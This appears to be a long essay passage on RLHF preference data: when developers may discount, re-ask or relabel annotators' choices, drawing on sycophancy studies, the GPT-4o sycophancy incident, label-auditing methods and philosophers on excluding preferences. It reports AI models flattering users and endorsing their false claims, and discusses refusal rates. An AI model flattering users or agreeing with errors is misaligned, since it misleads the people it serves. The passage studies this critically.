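The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a method that can leave some options unranked. They discard choices people made when they could not properly attend to the options or process the information. They then rank one option above another only if the remaining choices agree across contexts. Thoma recommends this method to economists who want to rely on people's own attitudes, because it does not force a ranking where those attitudes don't provide one.

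A designer could apply the method to the bread answers by showing both to 100 annotators twice, swapping their positions on the screen the second time. Suppose 60 annotators choose the long answer both times, 20 choose the short one both times, and 20 always choose the answer on the left. If the long answer had always been on the left, it would have won by 80 votes to 20. The method keeps the 80 consistent votes, 60 for the long answer and 20 for the short one, and leaves open which answer the other 20 annotators prefer.

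It also leaves the 60 annotators' preference for the long answer unchanged. A designer who wants to discount their votes needs separate evidence that the annotators would reject the influence of length, or a justification that does not depend on their being mistaken.

A designer who treats the preferences of the other 20 as undetermined still has to decide how to train the model. Excluding them gives the long answer 60 votes to 20, or odds of 3 to 1. Splitting their votes equally gives 70 to 30, or 2.3 to 1. With the weak penalty from earlier examples ($\beta = 0.1$), this difference changes the optimal policy's odds of giving the long answer by a factor of about 12.

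The designer has to choose one of these options, just as the cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that the director should arrange the food however she thinks will make customers best off. She can defend putting the fruit in front by pointing to its health benefits, but she cannot claim, based on Joe's choices, that he really prefers fruit.

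## Preferences for flattery and persuasive errors, and asking the annotator again

Joe knew what he was choosing between, wherever the cake stood, but an annotator who picks an answer because she believes a false statement in it does not. There is therefore a much stronger case for calling her choice a mistake. Suppose a user writes that bread goes stale because it dries out, so he keeps it in a sealed bag in the refrigerator. An annotator chooses an answer that praises his reasoning and adds a confident paragraph about moisture over one that explains that starch recrystallises faster in the cold, so the bag won't help much.

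If the annotator believed the paragraph about moisture, telling her about the starch should change her choice, and the new choice would still be her own. But if she knew the paragraph was wrong and chose the answer because it treated the user kindly, the fact about starch gives her no reason to switch.

### Convincing wrong answers

Much of the research on this problem starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and, for each, had a model write two replies to a user who stated it, one correcting the user with an explanation and the other agreeing. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they sampled 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

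Five crowd workers then compared each pair without the internet or any other way to check facts. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The reward model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, and scored the agreeing reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the replies did not flatter them. A vote for a wrong reply therefore probably reflected a mistaken belief about the facts, although a worker could also have liked its tone. Telling the workers which reply was false and asking them to choose again would have separated the two explanations, but Sharma and colleagues did not do this. They call the dataset a proof of concept and recommend more thorough fact-checking for a definitive test.

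A second analysis examined which features predicted annotators' choices in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

### How strongly people favour agreement

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI grader judge how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In one check, the grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 responses. The researchers applied the grader to three sets of human preferences. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both responses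 agreed with the user equally.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Wins for the more agreeable response when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, and conclude that this undermines the simple account in which people teach models to flatter them. But training can amplify a weak preference. If agreement alone caused the 59%, agreement would add about 0.36 units of reward, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy's odds of giving the more agreeable response would rise about 35-fold.

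Much of the preference for agreeable responses was appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, people chose the more agreeable response about 14 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, in both the Anthropic data and Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in the Anthropic data and −2 in Community Alignment.

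Annotators' situations differed across the datasets. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, Anthropic's crowd workers imagined that they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. Chatbot Arena voters also usually compare answers from two different models, so some of the margin there may come from better models that also agree more.

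These results are a reason not to penalise agreement everywhere, since such a penalty would also lower the scores of responses that rightly confirm what a user said. But if users in a dataset are mostly right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, even with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking and reweighting the data separately for valid and invalid claims.

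### Mistakes about accuracy and a wish for warmth

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another had instructions to treat it as unreasonable and unacceptable. People who talked to the approving version rated its responses 9% higher and trusted it more. They also felt more strongly that they had been right and were less willing to make amends.

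Participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version they used. Some users of the approving version mistakenly called it "fair" or "free from bias", although it would have approved of nearly anything they had done. However, the other version condemned everyone, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned each of 200 people to discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, including an ordinary one. The "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

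On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective chatbot 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. The policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody in these conversations was preferring an error. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the chatbot expressed it.

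Some people who prefer a sycophantic chatbot seem to know what they are choosing. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that their choice "understood me best", but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Someone who wants to feel understood has not made a factual mistake that a designer could correct.

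Replies can be warm without being flattering, though. Participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) rated replies that ranged from critical to extremely flattering, and in most conditions they found the sycophantic ones less warm. Cheng and colleagues also varied tone separately, in an experiment where 804 people read replies to written dilemmas. A friendlier style changed how participants saw the chatbot, but not how they judged the behaviour in the dilemma.

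*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what people think once they know about the flattery. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger version added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

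Both warnings slightly reduced trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and the stronger one lowered the rated quality of the responses by 0.14. Neither changed how understood and cared for people felt. Neither had a clear effect on how right people thought they had been, although a small effect is possible. People therefore still seem to want warmth after a warning. But the banner was a weak form of information, because it described the chatbot in general and did not tell anyone that the chatbot was wrong about their own conflict.

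A stronger test would be to point out the error and ask the annotators again. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose the kind but wrong answer about the sealed bag. After reading a reliable source on starch, 45 of them switch. Those 45 had misjudged the facts, while the other 15 may value kindness more than accuracy or may not believe the source. The designer could then show all 100 a kind answer and a curt one that are both correct. If 70 choose the kind one, most annotators want warmth and accuracy together, which the original pair did not offer. Reversing the 60 labels would train the model to give the curt answer, so it would be better to write a third answer that is both kind and correct.

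### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version on the 28th.

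The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed.

In a small trial before the new model's release, users seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

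Some of the approving users may have believed false reassurance, while others may have enjoyed the tone. OpenAI's account has no evidence to tell the two groups apart. The company justified the withdrawal by citing safety, users' welfare and its published rules for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. Those may be good reasons, but they are not evidence that the users misreported what they liked. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

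### Finding the labels to ask about

Some researchers would handle such errors without going back to the annotator. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how likely an annotator's choice is to match her true preference. In its test, the adjusted model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. A designer who uses this method still has to estimate what the annotator failed to notice, whereas asking her again lets her decide.

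Developers cannot ask again about every label, so they need a way to pick out the doubtful ones. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model would change if one label counted slightly more. They measure the effect on a small set of trusted labels:

$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d_i)$$

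Here $\nabla \ell(d_i)$ is the direction in which label $d_i$ affects the model's parameters, $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is how the error on the trusted set changes with the parameters. A positive value means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels.

To look for length bias in Anthropic's data, the researchers built a trusted set in which the preferred responses were helpful and short. People then reviewed the 100 most suspect labels and 100 random ones. They judged 47 of the suspect labels wrong, 38 right and 15 ties, compared with 13 wrong, 69 right and 18 ties in the random sample.

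The method finds errors much more often than chance, but reversing all 100 suspect labels without asking the annotators would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38. If the developer asked the original annotators, they could confirm those 38 labels. The results also depend on the trusted set. If it consisted of concise answers, the method would probably flag the original bread label even if the annotator simply liked the closing summary.

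In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, about a third of repeated judgements reversed without any new information. To measure a fact's effect, a developer should therefore ask some annotators again with the fact and others without it, then compare how many in each group change their answers.

### What annotators believe about the model

The annotator may lack information about the model rather than the answers. Suppose she compares two videos of a self-driving car, one fast and one cautious, both without incident. If she expects the trained car to drive perfectly, she may sensibly prefer the fast video. But a car that imitates fast driving imperfectly may hit someone. Similarly, a person judging medical answers may reward an exact dose because she assumes the trained model's doses will be accurate, when they will often be unreliable.

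*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives an ideal for such beliefs. Annotators should judge each action by what the best model obtainable from this round of training could do afterwards, which may be well short of perfect. Under simplifying assumptions, including error-free labels, the theory limits the damage from misjudging one action:

$$J \;\ge\; J^{*} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

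$J$ is the trained model's expected total reward, $J^{*}$ is the total with ideal beliefs, $\delta$ is the size of the annotator's error about the value of that action, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of one unit can put $J$ at most ten units below $J^{*}$.

In simulations on a small grid with a cliff, an agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.4 when the simulated annotator knew this and −8.5 when the annotator assumed it had perfect control. An agent with perfect control scored 7.9 when the annotator knew this and 3.5 when the annotator thought it moved at random half the time. But an agent that moved at random 10% of the time did best when the annotator wrongly assumed it had perfect control.

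In the experiment with people, one group first watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third saw no video. After attention checks, each group had 46 people. Those who saw the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who saw good driving. Neither group differed clearly from the third, so the experiment does not show which video changed people's preferences. The researchers recommend telling annotators about a model's known limitations and showing them its current behaviour as training proceeds. But their result also shows that developers can shift preferences by choosing which behaviour to show.

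### Editing what the model inferred

People can also correct the conclusion that a model draws from a choice without changing the choice itself. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A language model had first described ten dimensions for each domain, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, some participants saw three written inferences about what they liked. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could move it along a five-step scale from "skip" to "love".

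The final model of a person combines her choices and her edits:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{choices}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar{\theta}\|^2$$

$\theta$ holds the weight she gives to each dimension, and $\bar{\theta}$ holds the weights her edits imply. $\mu$ sets how much the edits count, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights from growing too large.

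| Type of edit | Change in accuracy, dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no clear effect) |
| Five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

Accuracy here means predicting the same person's other choices. Participants preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in all four cases, including films with the keep-or-remove version, where the edits had not improved the predictions. So a person's preference for an edited summary doesn't prove that it predicts her choices better.

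Predicting someone's choices is also the wrong test for an error that affects all of them. If an annotator always mistakes length for thoroughness, a profile that says she likes long answers will predict her choices well. She might correct it to say that she cares about thoroughness, and the predictions would get worse even though the profile had become more accurate. The interface lets her make that correction, but only in terms the language model supplied. If the list has an entry for conciseness but none for closing summaries, she can't explain what she liked about the long bread answer.

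### Training people to answer in a given form

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted people's choices between routes to match the learning algorithm's assumptions. In their driving game, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. A car four moves from the destination might take either of two three-move routes. One route collects two coins and ends five moves from the destination, while the other collects none and ends one move away.

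| Route | Points so far | Best possible final total | Shortfall from the best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect two coins | −1 | 44 | 2 |
| Drive straight there | −3 | 46 | 0 |

An algorithm predicts that people will choose the coins if it assumes they compare points earned so far, and the direct route if it assumes they compare shortfalls, which the researchers call regret. People with the same goal could give either answer, depending on how they understand the question.

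The researchers tried three ways of closing this gap. When they displayed the relevant figure beside each route, people's choices moved towards it. Teaching people to calculate the figure also worked, in a test with ten people per group. But when people learned to calculate regret in one game and then judged routes in another, their choices did not move towards regret, possibly because the task had tired them. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small effect in the intended direction. In a game involving chance, another wording significantly moved people towards a rule the researchers had not intended.

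Training participants is more honest than silently relabelling their choices. The participants knew what the researchers had asked them to do, and they actually made each recorded choice. Silent relabelling falsifies the record and gives annotators no chance to object.

However, the researchers had given everyone the scoring rules, so the researchers knew what a good route was and could teach a way of expressing it. Nobody has given annotators a scoring rule for the bread answers, so training them to compare answers by information per word would give them a goal rather than help them express one they already had. A developer could still use their labels to train a model to be concise, but could not cite the labels as evidence that people prefer concise answers.

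### When informing becomes steering

Min and colleagues also simulated a way of guiding annotators, which shows how easily guidance can pass one person's taste on to another. A simulated expert, Alice, labels a small set of answers. A simulated novice, Bob, labels a large set, learns which of his labels conflict most with hers, and adjusts how he weighs four qualities. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%.

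Alice's weights, which earlier work had tuned for RewardBench, were 1.04 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. If Bob had overlooked factual errors, learning to give correctness more weight would correct a mistake. But learning to mark down wordy answers might only replace his taste with one that suits the benchmark. His agreement with Alice would rise in both cases, so a rise doesn't show whether his judgement improved or he only conformed to her preferences.

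Information helps an annotator pursue her own aim if it is true and relevant to that aim, and if she remains free to keep her answer. The fact about starch meets these conditions for someone who wants an accurate explanation. "Experts prefer shorter answers" may be true, but it gives her no new fact about the bread and suggests which answer the developer wants. Paying or rehiring annotators according to how often they agree with experts would put even more pressure on them.

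Asking only some annotators again can bias the results, even if the question is worded neutrally. Suppose 100 annotators split evenly between two answers, and a third of each group would switch if asked again. A developer who dislikes the long answer asks only the 50 who chose it. About 17 switch, so the long answer now loses 33 to 67, though no one has learned anything new. If the developer asks all 100, about 17 switch in each direction and the split stays even.

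Influence functions create this imbalance because they select labels that conflict with the trusted set. A developer who uses them should also ask again about a random sample of the other labels, give annotators the same information about both answers, and keep both their first and second choices.

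## Informed preferences that harm or discriminate

Asking annotators again corrects mistakes, but some annotators will stand by a choice that could hurt someone. Suppose a user asks how to make a poisonous gas from cleaning products. One response gives working instructions, the other refuses, and an annotator chooses the instructions. The developer tells her what the gas would do to people in a closed room. She still chooses the instructions, because the user asked a chemistry question and only that response answered it.

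Her vote doesn't result from missing information, so a developer who discounts it is overruling an informed, stable preference. The developer needs a reason that holds even though she knows what she wants.

One possible reason to override an informed preference is harm to the chooser. An annotator may prefer a dangerous crash diet to a slower one and accept the risk. If she alone were going to follow the diet, overruling her would be paternalism. But her label trains a model that will recommend the same diet to people who never accepted the risk, so in preference data harm to the chooser soon becomes harm to others. In the gas example, the obvious reason is harm to others, since the people who would breathe the gas have no say in the choice.

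Prejudice can be a reason to correct a preference even when no single answer is dangerous. An annotator may prefer one of two identical letters because it is signed with a name common in her own ethnic group. One such vote hurts nobody, but a model trained on thousands of them will treat some people worse because of who they are. Finally, a developer may overrule someone's preferences because poverty or oppression may have taught her to want little, and claim to be helping her.

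### Finding the preference in the data

A developer has to notice a preference before overruling it. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find preferences that nobody thought to look for. The method converts the two responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning, and subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes the difference with 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.

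To make a feature readable, a language model compares five pairs with large values and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate with its values. They then fit the votes with

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

where $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$ and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. This estimates how a feature relates to winning when length is equal.

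On average, the features capture 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance. They also resemble the reasons people give. In Community Alignment, where some annotators explained their choices, 60% of explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points a response's chance of winning changes when it has the feature and the other response does not.

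| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role play | −14 |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset | Fulfils a harmful request | −34 |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
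| PRISM | Keeps a neutral tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

LMArena users vote against refusals, while annotators in two other datasets vote against complying with harmful requests. A developer who mixes these datasets trains on conflicting signals.

A change of −31 points means that a refusal beats a non-refusal of equal length about 34.5% of the time. That is a reward gap of 0.64, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would cut the optimal policy's odds of refusing by a factor of about 600. Many of these votes may be sensible, since the feature covers all refusals and a user whose harmless request is refused has good reason to vote against the refusal. But the preference for sexual content persisted when the researchers excluded every pair with an explicit refusal, so annoyance at refusals does not fully explain that preference.

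Knowing which feature annotators voted against also doesn't show why they did. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one prompt, someone asked for outfit ideas for a formal event and received advice about renting clothes to protect the environment. The annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, so a developer who reversed their votes to defend the environment would have misunderstood them.

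### Relabelling for safety

Movva and colleagues looked at LMArena pairs with large values of the refusal feature and judged that the refusals were correct and the other responses often unsafe. They then ranked the pairs by that value and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs from the top, without judging each pair separately.

They then trained a small reward model on the original labels and on the altered ones. Its accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points that the paper reports as 37%. Accuracy on the other questions stayed within the margin of error.

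The questions come from *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that each safety question has one response marked as correct and three marked as wrong. The reward model succeeds if it gives the correct response the highest score, so guessing would yield 25%. Training on the original labels had therefore made it rank the correct responses low, and after relabelling it still failed on more than half the questions. Like other tests on fixed responses, the benchmark does not measure how often a chatbot trained with that reward model would cause harm.

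The score also does not show what the reward model learned. Where the correct response is a refusal, a model that favours all refusals scores as well as one that detects danger. The benchmark's other subsets cover areas such as mathematics, factual accuracy and following instructions, and would hardly detect a new tendency to avoid writing dark fiction. The finding of "no cost to general performance" is therefore limited to the kinds of performance the benchmark measures.

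The benchmark's labels also reflect somebody's judgement. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including this one. They found that the most common source of error was a mechanical rule that marked a response correct because it fit the benchmark's design, even when another response was better.

### Whose standard the new labels express

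Movva and colleagues give four LMArena examples from the pairs where the feature is strongest, and all four are requests for fiction. One user wanted an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. The other three requests have sexual themes or dwell on bodily functions, and in one of them the model that refused objected that the character was a minor. There are strong reasons to refuse sexual material about children. The cannibal interview is in bad taste, but it is hard to say whom it would hurt.

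After relabelling, the record falsely states that the user who asked for this interview preferred the refusal, and no fact about cannibalism would make that true. The new label records the researchers' view that the refusal was right. Because the refusal is now the winning response, the label also passes on the content policy of the company whose model refused.

Movva and colleagues call such votes "misaligned", which is a moral judgement rather than a finding about the voters. When they also reversed 1,000 labels in the data behind LMArena's ranking of models, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, enough to turn an even contest into a 66% chance of winning. The adjusted ranking may be a better guide to which model to deploy, but it no longer shows which model users preferred.

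### Three arguments for leaving preferences out

Utilitarian philosophers faced this problem long before AI developers did. If the best policy is the one that satisfies the most preferences, weighted by strength, then a cruel policy can be the best one. Suppose a thousand spectators each gain one unit of satisfaction from watching a man suffer, and he loses 500. The total is positive, so by this standard making him suffer is better than sparing him.

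The economist John Harsanyi defended a preference-based utilitarianism in a paper reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982). He held that a person's own preferences are the final criterion of what is good for that person. His theory corrects errors by replacing people's actual preferences with informed ones. It then excludes some preferences that remain after this correction, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

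Harsanyi argues that our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. Someone who wants others to be hurt remains a member of the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". His wish for food or shelter still counts in full.

This argument depends on the annotator's motive. It applies to an annotator who wants the gas instructions because she would enjoy the thought of someone using them, but not to the one who was interested in the chemistry.

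The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction in *The DeFunis Case*, a 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books. He wanted to explain why a Texas law school had wronged a black applicant by excluding him, even if most Texans preferred segregation. He separated personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should get. If officials count external preferences, someone's chances depend partly on how much others respect him. In one of Dworkin's examples, healthy racists want scarce medicine to go to a white patient over a black patient who needs it more.

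External preferences also distort the count when they favour other people. Suppose 40 residents of a town want a swimming pool, 45 want a theatre, and 15 would use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes. The pool wins by 55 to 45 if everyone is counted, but the theatre wins by 45 to 40 if only those who would use the buildings are counted. In the first count, each swimmer benefits from other people's approval of his hobby as well as from his own preference.

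A reader objected that charity depends on external preferences too. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Dworkin agreed that such preferences need not be bad and that every liberal has some, but he argued that their popularity cannot justify a policy. A government can justify a welfare programme by counting personal preferences alone, or by what he called an ideal argument, for example that the programme is fair. Neither justification is weaker when most people's external preferences are against the programme.

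Dworkin's distinction fits preference data awkwardly. LMArena voters judge answers to their own requests, so a vote for a lurid story is mostly a personal preference, and his argument gives no reason to exclude it. A paid annotator often judges what somebody else should receive. If developers excluded every such judgement, they would lose most of the judgements they hired her to make. A sensible way to apply the distinction is to keep her estimate of what helps the user and exclude her view of which users deserve help.

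The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), asks at which stage a society should stop objectionable preferences. Legal rights usually work as output filters, which block certain results after officials have counted everyone's preferences. Input filters keep some preferences out of the count. Goodin favours input filters, a method he calls laundering preferences, because officials who weigh a wish to humiliate someone have already disrespected that person, even if a right later prevents the humiliation.

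Goodin offers five grounds for laundering, and most of them appeal to the person's own preferences:

- Her choice may reflect ignorance and not what she prefers.
- She may have agreed, openly or implicitly, to give up meddling in other people's lives if they give up meddling in hers.
- She may wish that she did not have the preference.
- Other things she wants may commit her to rejecting it.
- The reason for counting preferences at all may rule it out, as Harsanyi's appeal to sympathy does.

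A developer can test some of these grounds by asking the annotator. If she says she wishes she did not favour certain names, discounting that tendency does what she wants. Only the fifth ground supports overruling her, because it applies even if she objects.

### Excluding a vote and reversing it

All three arguments support leaving a preference out, but none supports recording the opposite preference, as relabelling does. The spectators' pleasure should count for nothing, but that does not mean they would pay to stop the suffering.

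In training, however, leaving votes out is not always neutral. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators choose the gas instructions and 30 choose the refusal. If the developer deletes the 70 votes, the remaining 30 are unanimous, and the reward model learns that people always prefer the refusal. This has nearly the same effect as reversing the 70 votes. To remove the preference without inventing another, the developer has to delete all 100 votes, but then this comparison doesn't teach the model to refuse. The reason to refuse has to come from outside the votes, for example from the argument that nobody should help to poison people. A developer who accepts that argument can add a training example marked as the company's rule, without attributing it to the annotators.

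### Drawing the line, and drawing it openly

Harsanyi admitted that he had no general theory of which interests are legitimate. He listed resentment among the preferences to exclude, but a clerk who resents a colleague's higher pay for the same work may be objecting to an injustice. Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences seems easier to apply because it does not require anyone to judge whether a preference is good, though he conceded that the two can be impossible to separate. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own company, but it may rest on contempt for other people. Both approaches require contestable judgements about motives, whoever makes them and with whatever authority.

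Annotators could help decide which preferences to set aside. Goodin argues that people often suppress selfish preferences when they decide together. He cites Thai villagers whose votes on public works differed from what they had said beforehand, as the good of the community came to matter more to them during the discussion. A developer could therefore ask annotators both which response they want and which response the model should give to anyone who asks. The chemistry enthusiast might choose the instructions for herself and the refusal for everyone. But the second question invites the external preferences that Dworkin distrusts, and Goodin accepts that it would not filter out principled malice.

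Dworkin distinguishes equal treatment, which is an equal share of some benefit or burden, from treatment as an equal, which is the right to the same concern and respect as anyone else. A parent with one dying child and one uncomfortable child shows equal concern by giving the last dose of medicine to the dying child, not by tossing a coin. Discounting an annotator's prejudiced label denies her an equal share of influence, but it can still treat her as an equal if the same rule applies to everyone and her other labels count as before. Removing all her labels because some were prejudiced would fail this test, and so would a rule that excluded labels expressing contempt for one religion but not for another.

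Secrecy is harder to defend. Goodin models an input filter on a rule that keeps racist arguments out of parliamentary debate. Everybody knows the rule, and a majority can repeal it. He also relies on elections to check officials who disregard what people say they want. If a program silently reverses an annotator's label, the annotator has no such check and cannot point out that the story was satire or that the refusal was absurd.

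### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Some preferences harm mainly the people who hold them, and reflect what those people have had to put up with. Sen and Williams observe that someone under a severely oppressive regime may not dare to desire freedom, or may lack the experience to think of it. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when they have shrunk to fit a person's options. Jon Elster's chapter in the same volume is titled "Sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

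Suppose a woman asks for career advice and is shown two answers, one recommending a poorly paid job near her parents and the other a better job in the city. She prefers the first. A developer might suspect that she has learned not to hope for more. Some patterns in preference data could raise the same suspicion. In Community Alignment, answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices and respect for authority gained 17 points, and Movva and colleagues found that this preference varied in strength between countries.

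But discounting her vote can insult her. She may have weighed the salary against her parents' need for care and made the same choice a richer person would have made in her place. The developer would be treating her circumstances as proof that she doesn't know what she wants. Comfort shapes preferences too, yet a developer who worries about adaptation is unlikely to discount a wealthy annotator's taste for ambitious advice. Dworkin argues that feeling insulted by a policy isn't enough to make it unjust, and that the treatment must also be objectively wrong. Discounting her vote would be objectively wrong because her preference would count for less due to other people's low opinion of her judgement.

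Adaptive preferences may still be harmful despite this reply. If a developer counts them without question, the model may recommend low-paid work to women who would have wanted something else. The better response is to change the annotator's options. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can measure only preferences on which its responses differ. If both answers are based on her staying near home, her vote cannot show whether she wants to leave. The developer could add an answer that explains how other people have combined a city job with caring for parents, and ask her again in confidence. If she keeps her choice, suspecting that she has adapted is no longer a good enough reason to overrule it.

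### Three labels

The vote for the gas instructions can be informed, free of malice and entirely personal, so neither Harsanyi's argument nor Dworkin's justifies discarding it. The reason to overrule it is that the instructions endanger people who took no part in the comparison, whatever the annotator's motive. An output filter suits this case well because the developer can keep the annotator's label as a record of what she preferred and still forbid the model to give such instructions, however high the reward. Her vote may still be useful. If she disliked the refusal because it explained nothing, the model could learn to say which products people must never mix without explaining how to produce the gas deliberately.

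The first difficulty is establishing that an annotator's votes follow the ethnicity of the names. When two letters differ only in the signature, she has to pick one, so a single choice proves nothing, but a pattern across many pairs can. Someone choosing at random would pick names from her own group in at least 18 of 20 such pairs only about once in 5,000 attempts. If votes do follow ethnicity, Dworkin's argument applies directly, because the chance that the model uses a name would depend on how highly annotators regard that name's ethnic group.

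Here exclusion is enough, and reversal would be a mistake. If the letters are otherwise identical, the developer should record a tie, because a reversed label would teach the model to favour the other group. If the letters also differ in quality, the developer should remove only the influence of the name, as in the experiment with planted name biases, and keep the annotator's judgement of the writing. A developer who wants the model to use minority names more often than chance needs a separate argument. Dworkin gave such an argument for preferential admissions, which he defended on the ground that they would make society more equal.

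Developers have the least reason to overrule a vote for a crude political joke. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a party leader, and the annotator prefers a crude one to a mild one. Movva and colleagues report that flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in Anthropic's dialogue data, while PRISM's annotators dislike an informal tone. A developer who relabels the joke to match PRISM replaces one group's sense of humour with another's.

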